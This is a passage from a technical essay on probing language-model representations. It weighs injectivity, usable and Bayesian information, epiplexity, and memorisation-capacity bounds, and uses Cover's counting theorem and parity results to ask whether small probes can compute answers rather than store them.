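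Someone can still build a model that breaks the rule, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. Real computers also always round, which breaks the assumptions. If each of 768 activations takes 16 bits, there are $2^{12{,}288}$ possible vectors, fewer than the number of 787-token strings from GPT-2's vocabulary, so some of those strings must share a vector. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, though, so shared vectors hardly matter for ordinary text.

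Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared about five billion pairs of vectors from 100,000 prompts and found no two the same in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair at the last layer was 0.620 apart, while their threshold for a collision was 0.000001. Rounding the weights of several models to four or eight bits produced no collisions either.

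The result applies only to vectors that come from actual prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the components of a transformer are not strictly invertible, and that models are invertible only for a restricted set of inputs. This restriction doesn't matter for probing, because researchers only probe vectors that come from text.

More importantly, the theorem holds before training as well as after it, so an untrained network preserves all the information in the prompt, just as a trained one does. Ye and colleagues found that their probe did much better on a trained model than on a random one. Under the theorem's assumptions, a difference in mutual information could not explain that result.

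### Why preserving information is not enough

Encryption is injective too, since otherwise nobody could decrypt the message. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encryption to show that mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract the information. Suppose someone encrypts a text with RSA, a common encryption scheme, and the public key is known. With unlimited computing power, one could recover the text, so the encrypted version has exactly as much mutual information with any property of the text as the original does. In practice, a reader without the private key learns almost nothing from it.

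Recovering a prompt from a language model's activations is much easier than breaking RSA, but it takes more than a small probe. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the tokens in order, running candidates for each position through the model until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT needs the model and the vectors at every position of one layer. An ordinary probe receives only the last vector, and the researchers leave efficient recovery from that vector alone to future work.

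Nikolaou and colleagues infer that a probe's failure is not due to missing information. For the same reason, a probe's success is not evidence that the model put the information there, since a probe of unlimited power could work out the answer to a zebra puzzle from the activations of an untrained network.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a restricted family of readers, $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. (They call their measure $\mathcal{V}$-information, which has nothing to do with V-probing.) The uncertainty that remains after seeing $R$ is the lowest expected cross-entropy that readers in the family can reach or approach:

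$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Z \mid R)\right]$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the corresponding value for readers that see no representation and can only give fixed probabilities. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that any reader be able to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. It is also zero when the representation and the label are independent, even if the readers are restricted.

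Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. A reader that understands English but can't break codes learns almost nothing from an encrypted message but a lot once it is decrypted. Usable information also depends on direction, since computing $Z$ from $R$ may be easy even if computing $R$ from $Z$ is hard. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear way may contain a lot of information about it but little that a linear reader can use.

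Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of an estimate from $N$ examples. For typical families, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and it is larger for more complex families.

### The XOR calculation

Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair bits, and let the label $Z$ be their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Together the two bits determine $Z$, so the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

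A linear probe gives the probability that $Z$ is 1 as $\sigma(w_1 A + w_2 B + b)$. With its weights and bias at zero, it always outputs 50%, and its cross-entropy is 1 bit. Changing the weight on $A$ slightly would help only if $A$ alone helped predict $Z$, but $Z$ is 1 half the time whatever $A$ is. The same is true of $B$. Changing the bias doesn't help either, because the two labels are equally common. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so if no small change helps, no larger change does. The linear probe's usable information is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

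Now suppose that a frozen model also supplies the product $AB$. For bits,

$$Z = A + B - 2AB$$

so a linear probe can use the weights $k$, $k$ and $-2k$ with a bias of $-k/2$. The total is $k/2$ when $Z$ is 1 and $-k/2$ when $Z$ is 0. At $k = 10$, the cross-entropy is already below 0.01 bits, and it approaches 0 as $k$ grows. The usable information is now 1 bit.

An MLP probe can compute the product itself. With two hidden units, it can compute $A + B$ in one and $\max(0, A + B - 1)$, which equals $AB$, in the other. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives $Z$. This probe has nine parameters.

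| Reader | Bits extracted from $A$ and $B$ | Bits extracted from $A$, $B$ and $AB$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (mutual information) | 1 | 1 |
| MLP with two hidden units | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 0 | 1 |

The frozen model does the same multiplication in every row, but the gain appears only for the linear reader, because only that reader could not have done the multiplication itself. Usable information can therefore measure how much easier the model makes an answer to read, but the result depends on which family of readers the researcher chooses.

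Usable information also depends on how "linear" is defined. A flat boundary can classify three of the four combinations of $A$ and $B$ correctly, for example by answering 0 when both bits are 0 and 1 otherwise. A linear reader can thus reach 75% accuracy although its usable information is zero, so accuracy and bits can give different answers about whether a small probe has found anything. If the reader can instead set any probability on each side of the boundary, it extracts 0.31 bits.

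### Where the extra usable information comes from

In a blog post, Nottingham objects that examples like decryption bring in unacknowledged information through the choice of processing function. Someone has to know which function to apply, and a language model gets that knowledge from a huge amount of training data. She says she is not trained in the field and is quite unsure of this objection.

The objection fails against the RSA example. With the public key, a patient reader could encrypt every possible text and see which one matches, so the reader lacks only computing time. For language models, however, the objection is a good one. The data processing inequality treats the model as a fixed function, regardless of how it was found. The knowledge that distinguishes a trained network from a random one lies in the weights, which are constants in the chain from label to prediction. The probe's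 weights are also constants there, even though they were learned from labelled examples of the task.

### Limited data in place of a limited reader

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, put the limit on what the reader has learned. Their reader begins with prior beliefs about how representations relate to labels and updates them on a set of $N$ labelled examples, $d_N$. Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in cross-entropy that the representation then gives this reader:

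$$I_\theta(R \to Z \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Z \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Z \mid R, d_N)$$

Both terms measure the reader's beliefs against the true distribution. With no examples, the reader in the experiments cannot use the representation, so the value is zero. With unlimited examples, the value approaches the information usable by that kind of probe, or the full mutual information if some setting of the probe matches the true distribution. How fast the value rises between these two extremes is of most interest.

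The value can also be negative. When Pimentel and Cotterell gave probes only a few examples of English grammatical relations, the probes predicted worse with representations from BERT and two related models than with no representation. These models' vectors have many dimensions, so the probes overfitted. fastText vectors helped even with little data. In part-of-speech tagging, vectors that identified words but were otherwise random started well behind fastText and slowly caught up, as expected of two representations with the same mutual information but very different usefulness.

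*Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) used Bayesian mutual information alongside linear probes on networks that process molecules. It found that randomly initialised networks encode as much information about certain properties as pretrained ones, so comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

By this standard, the size of a probe's training set is part of the result. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on far fewer items than Ye and colleagues did. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the smaller training set is better evidence that the answers were easy to extract.

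### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the reader's computing time instead and separate what it can learn from what will always look random to it. For a dataset $D$ and a time limit $T$, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate samples, within the limit. They choose the program $P^*$ that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help:

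$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(D)}\right] \right\}$$

The length of the chosen program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures the structure that a reader with limited compute can find in the data. The expected length of the data when encoded with that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable to that reader.

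Finzi and colleagues list the principle that deterministic processing cannot create information as the first of three apparent paradoxes in information theory. Their simplest counterexample for readers with limited computing time is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. If it turns 256 bits into a million, the string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. But if the generator is secure, almost all of the million bits look random to any reader with feasible computing time. The computation has created entropy for that reader, but it has not created any structure worth learning.

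They also trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. The models saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The starting row always determines the final row, so an unlimited reader would have no uncertainty under any rule. The trained models did very differently:

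- **Rule 15** produces periodic patterns. The models soon predicted as well as possible, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- **Rule 30** produces chaotic ones. The models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity low.
- **Rule 54** mixes order and disorder. The models kept improving slowly as training went on, and epiplexity was high.

Finzi and colleagues designed the measure mainly for choosing training data, but its conditional version suits probes. That version uses the best program for predicting labels from a given input, which could be the text or the representation. If the frozen model has already done most of the computation needed to predict the labels, a much shorter program should be enough when the input is the representation. The time limit matters a great deal because a program that solves zebra puzzles by trying every arrangement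 is also short. Unless the limit rules out such a search, a short program might do just as well with the text as input.

### Matching the probe to the model

None of these measures settles which probe a researcher should use. Hewitt and Liang argue for simple, and therefore weak, probes, while the case for mutual information calls for the strongest probe available. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) argues that to find out how much information a component of the model could extract from a representation, one should use a probe with exactly the same form as that component.

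For the last layer of a language model, this usually means a linear probe, because the next component is a linear map from the final vector to a score for each token. Earlier in the network, a linear probe may be too weak. For example, it cannot reliably tell even numbers from odd ones when their last digits lie on a circle, but a small MLP probe can. The model's next MLP layer, which typically has thousands of hidden units, could too.

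The principle supports one part of V-probing, which is reading the last layer with a linear probe, as Ye and colleagues do. But it doesn't support training the input embeddings, because no component that comes after the representation can change them.

Pimentel and colleagues tested the idea on syntax trees, which record which word in a sentence depends on which other word. Their probe had the form of an attention head, the transformer component that compares words at different positions by giving each pair a weight. The probe turned these weights into a probability for each possible tree. They estimated that the tree of an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from its variant ALBERT and 25.5 from another variant, RoBERTa.

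A more restricted probe, which had to use the same matrix for both words in a pair, extracted only 23 bits, so relying on it would have underestimated how much information an attention head can extract from these models. An untrained network with BERT's architecture gave no comparable result, which suggests that training made the trees available.

Pimentel and colleagues warn that their measure is an upper bound on how much a component could extract, and that they do not know how much any component does extract. When they turned the weights of BERT's own attention heads into trees in the same way, none of the heads came close to matching the syntax. The heads may each use a different part of the tree, or the model may make little use of the trees at all.

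## How many labels a small probe can memorise

The data processing inequality treats a probe's weights as constants. But training sets those weights using the labels, so a trained probe can add what its weights have stored about the training labels, which the representation may lack. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this stored information can help a probe, and offer the proof as support for premise 2 of the argument from size, that nothing so small could produce the answers by itself.

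### A limit on training accuracy

The proof assumes that the frozen model doesn't help the probe predict the labels. A fair coin toss assigns each of the $N$ training items the label 0 or 1, so the labels $Y^N$ have $N$ bits of entropy and the inputs give no information about them. The probe's trained parameters $\Theta$ have at most $P$ bits of entropy. Let $a$ be the expected training accuracy, the share of the $N$ labels that the probe gets right.

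1. The inputs are fixed, so the predictions $\hat{Y}^N$ depend on the labels only through the parameters. By the data processing inequality, the predictions have no more information about the labels than the parameters do. The parameters have at most $P$ bits of entropy, so they have at most $P$ bits of information about anything, and so do the predictions.
2. The labels started with $N$ bits of uncertainty, and the predictions remove at most $P$ of them. At least $N - P$ bits remain.
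3. The uncertainty about the whole list is at most the sum of the uncertainties about each label. Someone who knows the prediction for item $i$ only has to wonder whether it is wrong. If it is wrong with probability $e_i$, this leaves at most $h_2(e_i)$ bits, where $h_2(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. (This is Fano's inequality for two classes.) So $N - P \le \sum_i h_2(e_i)$.
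4. The graph of $h_2$ bends downward, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the $h_2(e_i)$ is at most $h_2$ of the average error, $1 - a$. Since $h_2(1-a) = h_2(a)$, this gives $h_2(a) \ge 1 - P/N$.
5. Pinsker's inequality gives $1 - h_2(a) \ge \frac{2}{\ln 2}\left(a - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$. Combining this with step 4 and solving for $a$ gives the result, which Zhang and colleagues call Proposition C.1:

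$$a \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\cdot\frac{P}{N}}$$

Because of the square root, a few bits can raise accuracy surprisingly far. The obvious method is to store $P$ of the labels and guess the rest, which gets 67% right on average with one bit for every three labels. A better method stores the majority label of each group of three and predicts it for the whole group. This gets 75% right on average, because all three labels agree a quarter of the time and two of them agree otherwise. Step 4 limits any method at this rate to about 83%, and Proposition C.1 to 84%.

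The proposition no longer limits accuracy once $P$ reaches $N/(2\ln 2)$, or about $0.72N$, because its right-hand side is then 100%. This is partly due to Pinsker's inequality. At the same value of $P$, step 4 still limits accuracy to about 95%, and it continues to give a limit below 100% until $P$ equals $N$. After that, the probe might store every label.

### Counting what a flat boundary can do

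The bound requires a value for $P$. A linear probe affects accuracy only through the labels it gives the $N$ items, so $P$ can be the base-2 logarithm of the number of different labelings the probe can produce as its weights vary. This way, we don't need to know how many bits each weight holds.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives this number, which became well known through a paper he published in 1965. Suppose the probe has $d$ weights, including the bias, and append a constant 1 to each input vector for the bias to multiply. Suppose also that the vectors are in general position, meaning that every $d$ of them are linearly independent. Then the number of labelings that a flat boundary can produce is

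$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

Cover and Efron trace the geometric result behind the formula to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

For example, two bits $A$ and $B$ give four points at the corners of a square, and a linear probe for them has three weights. The formula gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labelings. The missing two are XOR and its opposite.

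Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the proof, which adds the points one at a time. Take a labeling of the existing points that a flat boundary can produce. If such a boundary can also pass through the new point, nudging it one way or the other puts the new point in either class, so the labeling gives rise to two. If not, it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so exactly $C(N,d-1)$ of the old labelings count twice:

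$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$$

Applying this repeatedly, starting from the two ways to label a single point, gives the formula.

When $N$ is at most $d$, a flat boundary can produce every labeling. At $N = 2d$, it can produce exactly half of them. For large $d$, the share it can produce drops abruptly around this point, from nearly all labelings when there are noticeably fewer than two items per weight to almost none when there are noticeably more. Cover therefore gives the capacity of a linear classifier as two items per weight. The linear probe for evenness, with 769 weights, could typically fit random labels perfectly for up to about 1,538 items.

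Beyond that size, the probe makes errors, but it may still do better than guessing. For 100,000 training items, Cover's formula gives about $2^{6{,}494}$ labelings, so $P$ is 6,494 bits, or 0.065 bits per item. Proposition C.1 then limits training accuracy on random labels to 65%, however long the probe trains. Counting 16 bits for each weight would have given 12,304 bits and a limit of 71%.

The bound is weaker for a wider model and less data. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Zhang and colleagues studied, has vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe with a bias has 3,585 weights. With 20,000 training items, specifying one of the labelings the probe can produce takes about 13,600 bits, or 0.68 bits per item. The proposition then limits training accuracy on random labels to about 98%, and solving step 4 directly gives about 94%. A perfect fit to random labels becomes unlikely above 7,170 items,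 so 20,000 is still far too many for one, but the bound excludes very little else.

Real vectors may not be in general position, but that only reduces the number of labelings, so the limits still hold. Cover's count also applies to curved boundaries whose equations are linear in their coefficients, such as quadratic ones. With 768 activations as input, a quadratic boundary has 296,065 coefficients and could fit random labels for nearly 600,000 items. The count does not cover MLP probes or V-probing, where the trained parameters pass through nonlinear functions before they affect the answer.

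### How many bits a parameter holds

For V-probing, then, $P$ has to come from an estimate of bits per parameter. The safest estimate is the number of bits the computer uses to store each parameter, usually 16 or 32. But several groups have measured how much data networks can memorise, and found that it is far less than these bits could hold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on sequences of random tokens. Such sequences have no pattern to learn, so a trained model that predicts them better than chance must have stored information about them. The number of bits stored rose with dataset size, then levelled off at around 3.6 per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

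The figure is lower for stored facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1 bit after 100 exposures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports an even lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for small transformers trained on random labels.

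Tan, Du and Feng (2026) made the measurements closest to V-probing in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adds a small trainable change to the weight matrices of a frozen model. V-probing makes the same kind of change, but only to the embeddings. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, with 704 bits per sequence. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. On two Qwen2.5 models, the smallest adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter.

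Capacity depended heavily on where the trainable parameters were. Adapters in the MLP layers stored about 50% more than adapters of similar size in the attention layers. Tan and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains extra vectors that go in with the input. It stored only 0.19 bits per parameter, although this figure comes from a single run. V-probing also acts at the input, so its capacity could be closer to this figure than to LoRA's, but no one seems to have measured it.

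### The bound for V-probing

Zhang and colleagues do not give a value for $P$, so their paper does not show whether the bound limits their probe. The estimates below are calculated from the model's dimensions and published measurements, and do not appear in their paper.

Their probe for true-or-false zebra puzzles has three trainable parts:

- The rank-4 change to the embeddings has four shared vectors of 3,584 numbers and four numbers for each of the 152,064 entries in the embedding table, which makes 622,592.
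- The three special tokens around the query have their own embeddings, which makes 10,752.
- The linear probe at the end has 3,584 weights for each of two outputs, which makes 7,168.

The probe has 640,512 parameters. At 16 bits each, they could hold 10.2 million bits, or 512 for each of the 20,000 training labels. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold 115 bits per label, and at 2 bits each, 64. The bound requires fewer than 0.72 bits per label.

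This overstates the probe's capacity, because most of its parameters belong to tokens that never occur in the puzzles. The puzzles use a short list of words, such as names, pets and flowers. If they contain 300 different tokens, only about 33,500 of the trainable parameters can affect any answer. At 2 bits per parameter, the capacity is still 3.3 bits per label.

The next table shows how the limit on training accuracy with random labels depends on these choices. For comparison, it includes Ye and colleagues' probe, which has about 410,000 trainable numbers and was trained on 25.6 million mathematics problems of medium difficulty.

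| Probe | Bits per parameter | Bits per training label | Limit on training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, all parameters | 16 | 512 | none |
| Zebra puzzles, all parameters | 3.6 | 115 | none |
| Zebra puzzles, all parameters | 2 | 64 | none |
| Zebra puzzles, 300 tokens | 2 | 3.3 | none |
| Zebra puzzles, 300 tokens | 0.8 | 1.3 | none |
| Zebra puzzles, 300 tokens | 0.19 | 0.32 | 83% |
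| Mathematics problems, all parameters | 16 | 0.26 | 80% |
| Mathematics problems, all parameters | 3.6 | 0.058 | 64% |
| Mathematics problems, all parameters | 2 | 0.032 | 61% |

For the zebra probe, the bound is vacuous in every row but one. Getting a limit requires ignoring the unused tokens and using the figure for prompt tuning, which is surely too low for the linear probe at the end. By Cover's count, the linear probe alone might store 13,600 bits. Adding this to 0.19 bits for each of the other usable parameters gives 0.93 bits per label. Proposition C.1 is then vacuous again, and step 4 gives a limit of 99%. The bound is even weaker for the MATH and HaluEval probes because each had fewer than 8,000 training items.

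The zebra probe probably stored much less than it could have. It went through its training items only ten times, in about 6,250 steps, while the adapters that Tan and colleagues trained were still storing more after 100,000 steps. That training may well have been too short for the probe to memorise its training set, but the proposition is about capacity. Training the same probe on random labels and counting how many it gets right would settle the question.

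The bound does limit how much Ye and colleagues' probe could memorise, because their training set is very large relative to the probe. Assuming that they rarely repeated a problem, the probe could get at most 80% of random labels right, even at 16 bits per parameter.

### Why held-out accuracy changes the question

So far, everything has been about training accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, like most researchers, report held-out accuracy, and for that the bound is unnecessary.

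Suppose a coin toss also decides the label of each new item, independently of the old tosses and the inputs. The probe's weights depend on the old tosses, so its prediction for a new item has no mutual information with the new label, and its expected accuracy is 50%. This holds for any $P$, even if the probe has memorised every training label.

This makes it odd that Zhang and colleagues say their untrained-network results verify their theoretical conclusion. Those results measure accuracy on held-out items with real answers, while the proposition concerns training accuracy on random labels. The probe could have memorised every training answer and still scored close to chance on new puzzles.

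Memorisation may work well even on an untrained network. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a pretrained model and to a randomly initialised one. At first the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on the random model, against 2.80 on the pretrained one, because the random model's outputs were too small to express a confident prediction. After they added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. In V-probing, the final linear probe can do this scaling. So if memorised labels could explain the pretrained model's held-out scores, we would expect the untrained network to score similarly.

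The untrained-network test is therefore much better evidence than the proposition. Zhang and colleagues' argument for crediting the frozen weights depends on this test, which compares held-out scores directly and needs no estimate of capacity. Its weakness is the one already seen in the multiple-choice syllogisms, where the probe scored far above chance on an untrained network.

Success on held-out items shows that the probe did more than store unrelated labels, provided that those items are really new. A perfect score on the training items is weaker evidence, even when there are too many of them to memorise easily. Cover studied how often a new item is ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries that fit all the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the opposite class. With random labels that a flat boundary happens to fit, nearly every new item is ambiguous until there are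 more than two training items per weight. By his formula, about 22% of new items are ambiguous with 3,585 weights and 20,000 training items, and under 1% with 769 weights and 100,000 training items. Real labels are not random, and related items tend to lie close together, so a probe may generalise from fewer examples than this, but that still has to be shown by testing it on new items.

Success on held-out data doesn't show whether the probe read the answer from the representation or computed it. The probe might also have learned a shortcut, such as the difference in answer length that Zhang and colleagues removed from HaluEval.

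Zhang and colleagues argue that if a probe has high training accuracy on a large enough dataset, the frozen model's parameters must contain significant information about the labels. That would follow if the labels were random to anyone without those parameters, but a puzzle's answer is not random, because the puzzle's text determines it.

A probe too small to memorise its labels can still learn a rule that produces them. For example, a linear probe can tell even numbers from odd ones without using a frozen model. It takes ten inputs, one for each possible last digit, with a 1 for the digit that occurs and 0 for the others. With a bias, it has eleven weights, which hold 176 bits at 16 bits each. Proposition C.1 limits its training accuracy on a million randomly labelled numbers to 50.8%, but when the numbers are labelled even or odd, it gets all of them right, and it does the same on numbers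 it has never seen. Whether a few hundred thousand parameters could hold a rule for zebra puzzles depends on how much such a probe can compute.

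## Few parameters do not mean little computation

"Small" can mean that a function takes few bits to describe or that it takes few steps to compute. The argument from size depends on a limit on what a probe can compute, but a parameter count limits only what it can store. Such a limit can rule out a long list of answers to zebra puzzles without ruling out a rule for solving them, because the list grows with every puzzle added and the rule doesn't.

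### Bits to describe and steps to compute

One way to solve a zebra puzzle is to try every arrangement and keep those that fit the clues. An example from Zhang and colleagues has 14 clues about five houses, whose residents differ in name, cigar, flower, lunch and pet. Each trait can be assigned to the houses in 120 ways, so there are 120⁵, or about 25 billion, arrangements. The clues use a few fixed phrases, so a program that reads them and runs the search would fit in a few kilobytes. The trained parameters of Zhang and colleagues' probe take up about 1.3 megabytes at 16 bits each, roughly 300 times the size of a four-kilobyte program.

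(The search would find a problem with this example. The answer key puts Alice in house 1, but an arrangement with David in house 1 and Alice in house 5 also fits all 14 clues. Either the printed version lacks a clue or some puzzles in the dataset don't determine their answers, in which case no method could reliably score 100%.)

Correct answers to a million well-posed puzzles are therefore not random like the coin tosses that Proposition C.1 assumes. The solution templates that Ye and colleagues count for their mathematics problems are not random either. They find at least 90 trillion templates for the hard problems and conclude that a model with about 100 million parameters cannot have memorised them. The number of templates rules out a lookup table, but the program that generates the problems and their solutions is short.

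The number of steps limits a linear probe far more than it limits V-probing. A linear probe with two outputs on a vector of 3,584 numbers performs 7,168 multiplications, however hard the puzzle is, so it can't search through billions of arrangements. In V-probing, the trained parameters also act on the input of a network with seven billion weights, which performs billions of multiplications for every token. A network of the same size with random weights performs just as many, so the question is whether such a small trained part can direct all this computation to something useful.

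What a model can compute depends on how many steps it runs in sequence, as well as on the total number of steps. Ye and colleagues found that a model with 16 layers and vectors of 576 numbers solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and vectors of 1,920, although the shallower model was about twice as large. Tracing a chain of dependence takes several steps in a row, and extra parameters within a layer don't replace those steps.

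### Labels from a secret key

Cryptography provides labels that take few bits to describe but look random. AES, a widely used cipher, scrambles a block of 128 bits using a secret key that can also be 128 bits long. Suppose a researcher picks a key at random, encrypts each input and uses the first bit of the result as the label. Anyone who knows the key can compute a label in microseconds.

As far as anyone knows, a learner without the key can do no better than guess on new inputs, even after a million labelled examples. The best known attacks on the full cipher are only slightly faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. Training can't approach the key gradually, because changing one bit of the key changes about half of the labels.

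Eight 16-bit parameters could hold the 128-bit AES key, so a "probe" that ran AES with them could label every input correctly, but no known training method would find the right values. A linear probe with thousands of parameters would do no better than chance on new inputs.

| Labels for a million inputs | Bits to describe | Steps to compute one label | Can a feasible learner predict new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
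| Coin tosses | About a million | One lookup | No |
| Even or odd, from the last digit | A handful | One | Yes |
| Zebra puzzles | Some tens of thousands | Billions by plain search, far fewer by clever search | Depends on the learner |
| First bit of AES with a secret key | The key and a short program | Thousands at most | No, as far as anyone knows |

A probe would get the same held-out accuracy on the coin tosses as on the AES labels, even though the coin tosses take far more bits to describe. A count of bits can therefore show that a probe did not memorise its labels, but not whether it could have learned a rule that produces them.

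### What limits a linear probe

The real limit on a linear probe is its form. Suppose that one could compute the XOR of two bits $A$ and $B$, with a positive total meaning 1. The four possible inputs would require

$$b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, but adding the other two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, so no such weights exist.

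This proof does not depend on the probe's size. An MLP probe with nine parameters succeeds, but a linear probe with two million weights, applied to a representation containing a million copies each of $A$ and $B$, would still fail because its total would reduce to the same form.

XOR is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether the number of ones among $n$ bits is odd. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied machines that, like a linear probe, compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Each feature may be any function of some or all of the bits. They proved that such a machine can compute parity only if at least one feature depends on all $n$ bits.

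The proof works by averaging:

1. Suppose that each feature depends on at most $k$ bits. Any function of $k$ bits is a sum of products of at most $k$ of them, so the weighted sum is a polynomial of degree at most $k$.
2. Average this polynomial over all orderings of the bits. Reordering the bits doesn't change their parity, so the average still falls on the correct side of the threshold for every input.
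3. The average depends only on $m$, the number of ones, and it is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$.
4. The average must lie below the threshold at $m = 0$, above it at $m = 1$, below it at $m = 2$, and so on up to $m = n$. It therefore crosses the threshold at least $n$ times, which a polynomial of degree less than $n$ can't do. So $k$ must equal $n$.

A linear probe on the bits themselves can still do somewhat better than chance. The best flat boundary has an accuracy of

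$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^n}\binom{n-1}{\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor}$$

This is 75% for two bits, as before, and 58.8% for twenty. The probe can reach 58.8% just by outputting "odd" when there are at least eleven ones and "even" otherwise.

An MLP probe with 20 hidden units can compute the parity of 20 bits exactly, with 441 parameters. That is fewer than the 769 in a linear probe on 768 activations. (Whether training would find the right values for these 441 parameters is another matter.)

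### How random features weaken the limit

A linear probe can compute XOR if the representation also supplies the product $AB$. The network doesn't have to learn anything to provide a substitute for it. Consider one hidden unit with weights that a random draw might well give:

$$\varphi = \max(0,\; 0.7A + 0.4B - 0.5)$$

The unit outputs 0.6 when both bits are 1, 0.2 when only $A$ is, and 0 otherwise. For all four inputs,

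$$\text{XOR}(A,B) = 2A + B - 5\varphi$$

A linear probe that receives $A$, $B$ and $\varphi$ can thus compute XOR exactly. Nearly half of units with weights and bias drawn from a standard Gaussian would work equally well. The random unit provides the nonlinear step, and the trained probe provides the weights that combine the unit's output with $A$ and $B$ to produce XOR.

The same method works for more complicated functions. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that, for suitable activation functions, a linear combination of enough random hidden units can approximate any polynomial of bounded degree and coefficients. With bits written as 1 and −1, XOR is minus the product of the two bits, a polynomial of degree 2. The number of units in the theorem grows exponentially with the degree. The parity of $n$ bits has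 degree $n$, so for parity the number grows exponentially with $n$.

Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, prove that for parity this growth is unavoidable. They consider all $2^n$ parity functions on $n$ bits, one for each choice of which bits to count. If a linear reader is to approximate every one of them from features chosen without knowing which parity it will have to predict, the number of features $d$ must satisfy

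$$d \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\, 2^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is half the mean squared error. The labels are 1 and −1, so always predicting 0 gives $\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}$. With 20 bits and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the reader needs over a million features. The bound also applies to random features, including the activations of an untrained network.

Over all $2^n$ inputs, the $2^n$ parity functions are mutually perpendicular directions in a space of $2^n$ dimensions. A linear probe's predictions from $d$ features span at most $d$ dimensions, so on average they capture at most a fraction $d/2^n$ of a parity's variance. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 activations has 3,585 features, including the bias. If the network had learned nothing about the bits, the probe could capture on average at most 0.34% of the variance of a parity on 20 bits.

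This result is the kind of support that premise 2 needs, but it covers only squared error averaged over all parities. Parities of only a few bits can be much easier. Kamath and colleagues explain that an equally strong bound on classification errors would settle a long-standing question in the theory of circuits, so a proof is probably a long way off.

Yehudai and Shamir prove a similar limit for an even simpler target, a single hidden unit that outputs $\max(0, w^* \cdot x + b^*)$. It has $d + 1$ parameters for $d$ inputs, and computing it takes one pass through the inputs. Yet to approximate it from $r$ random features with weights $u_i$ and a mean squared error of at most 1/50, a linear reader needs

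$$r \cdot \max_i |u_i| \;\ge\; \frac{e^{c\,d}}{200\,d^4}$$

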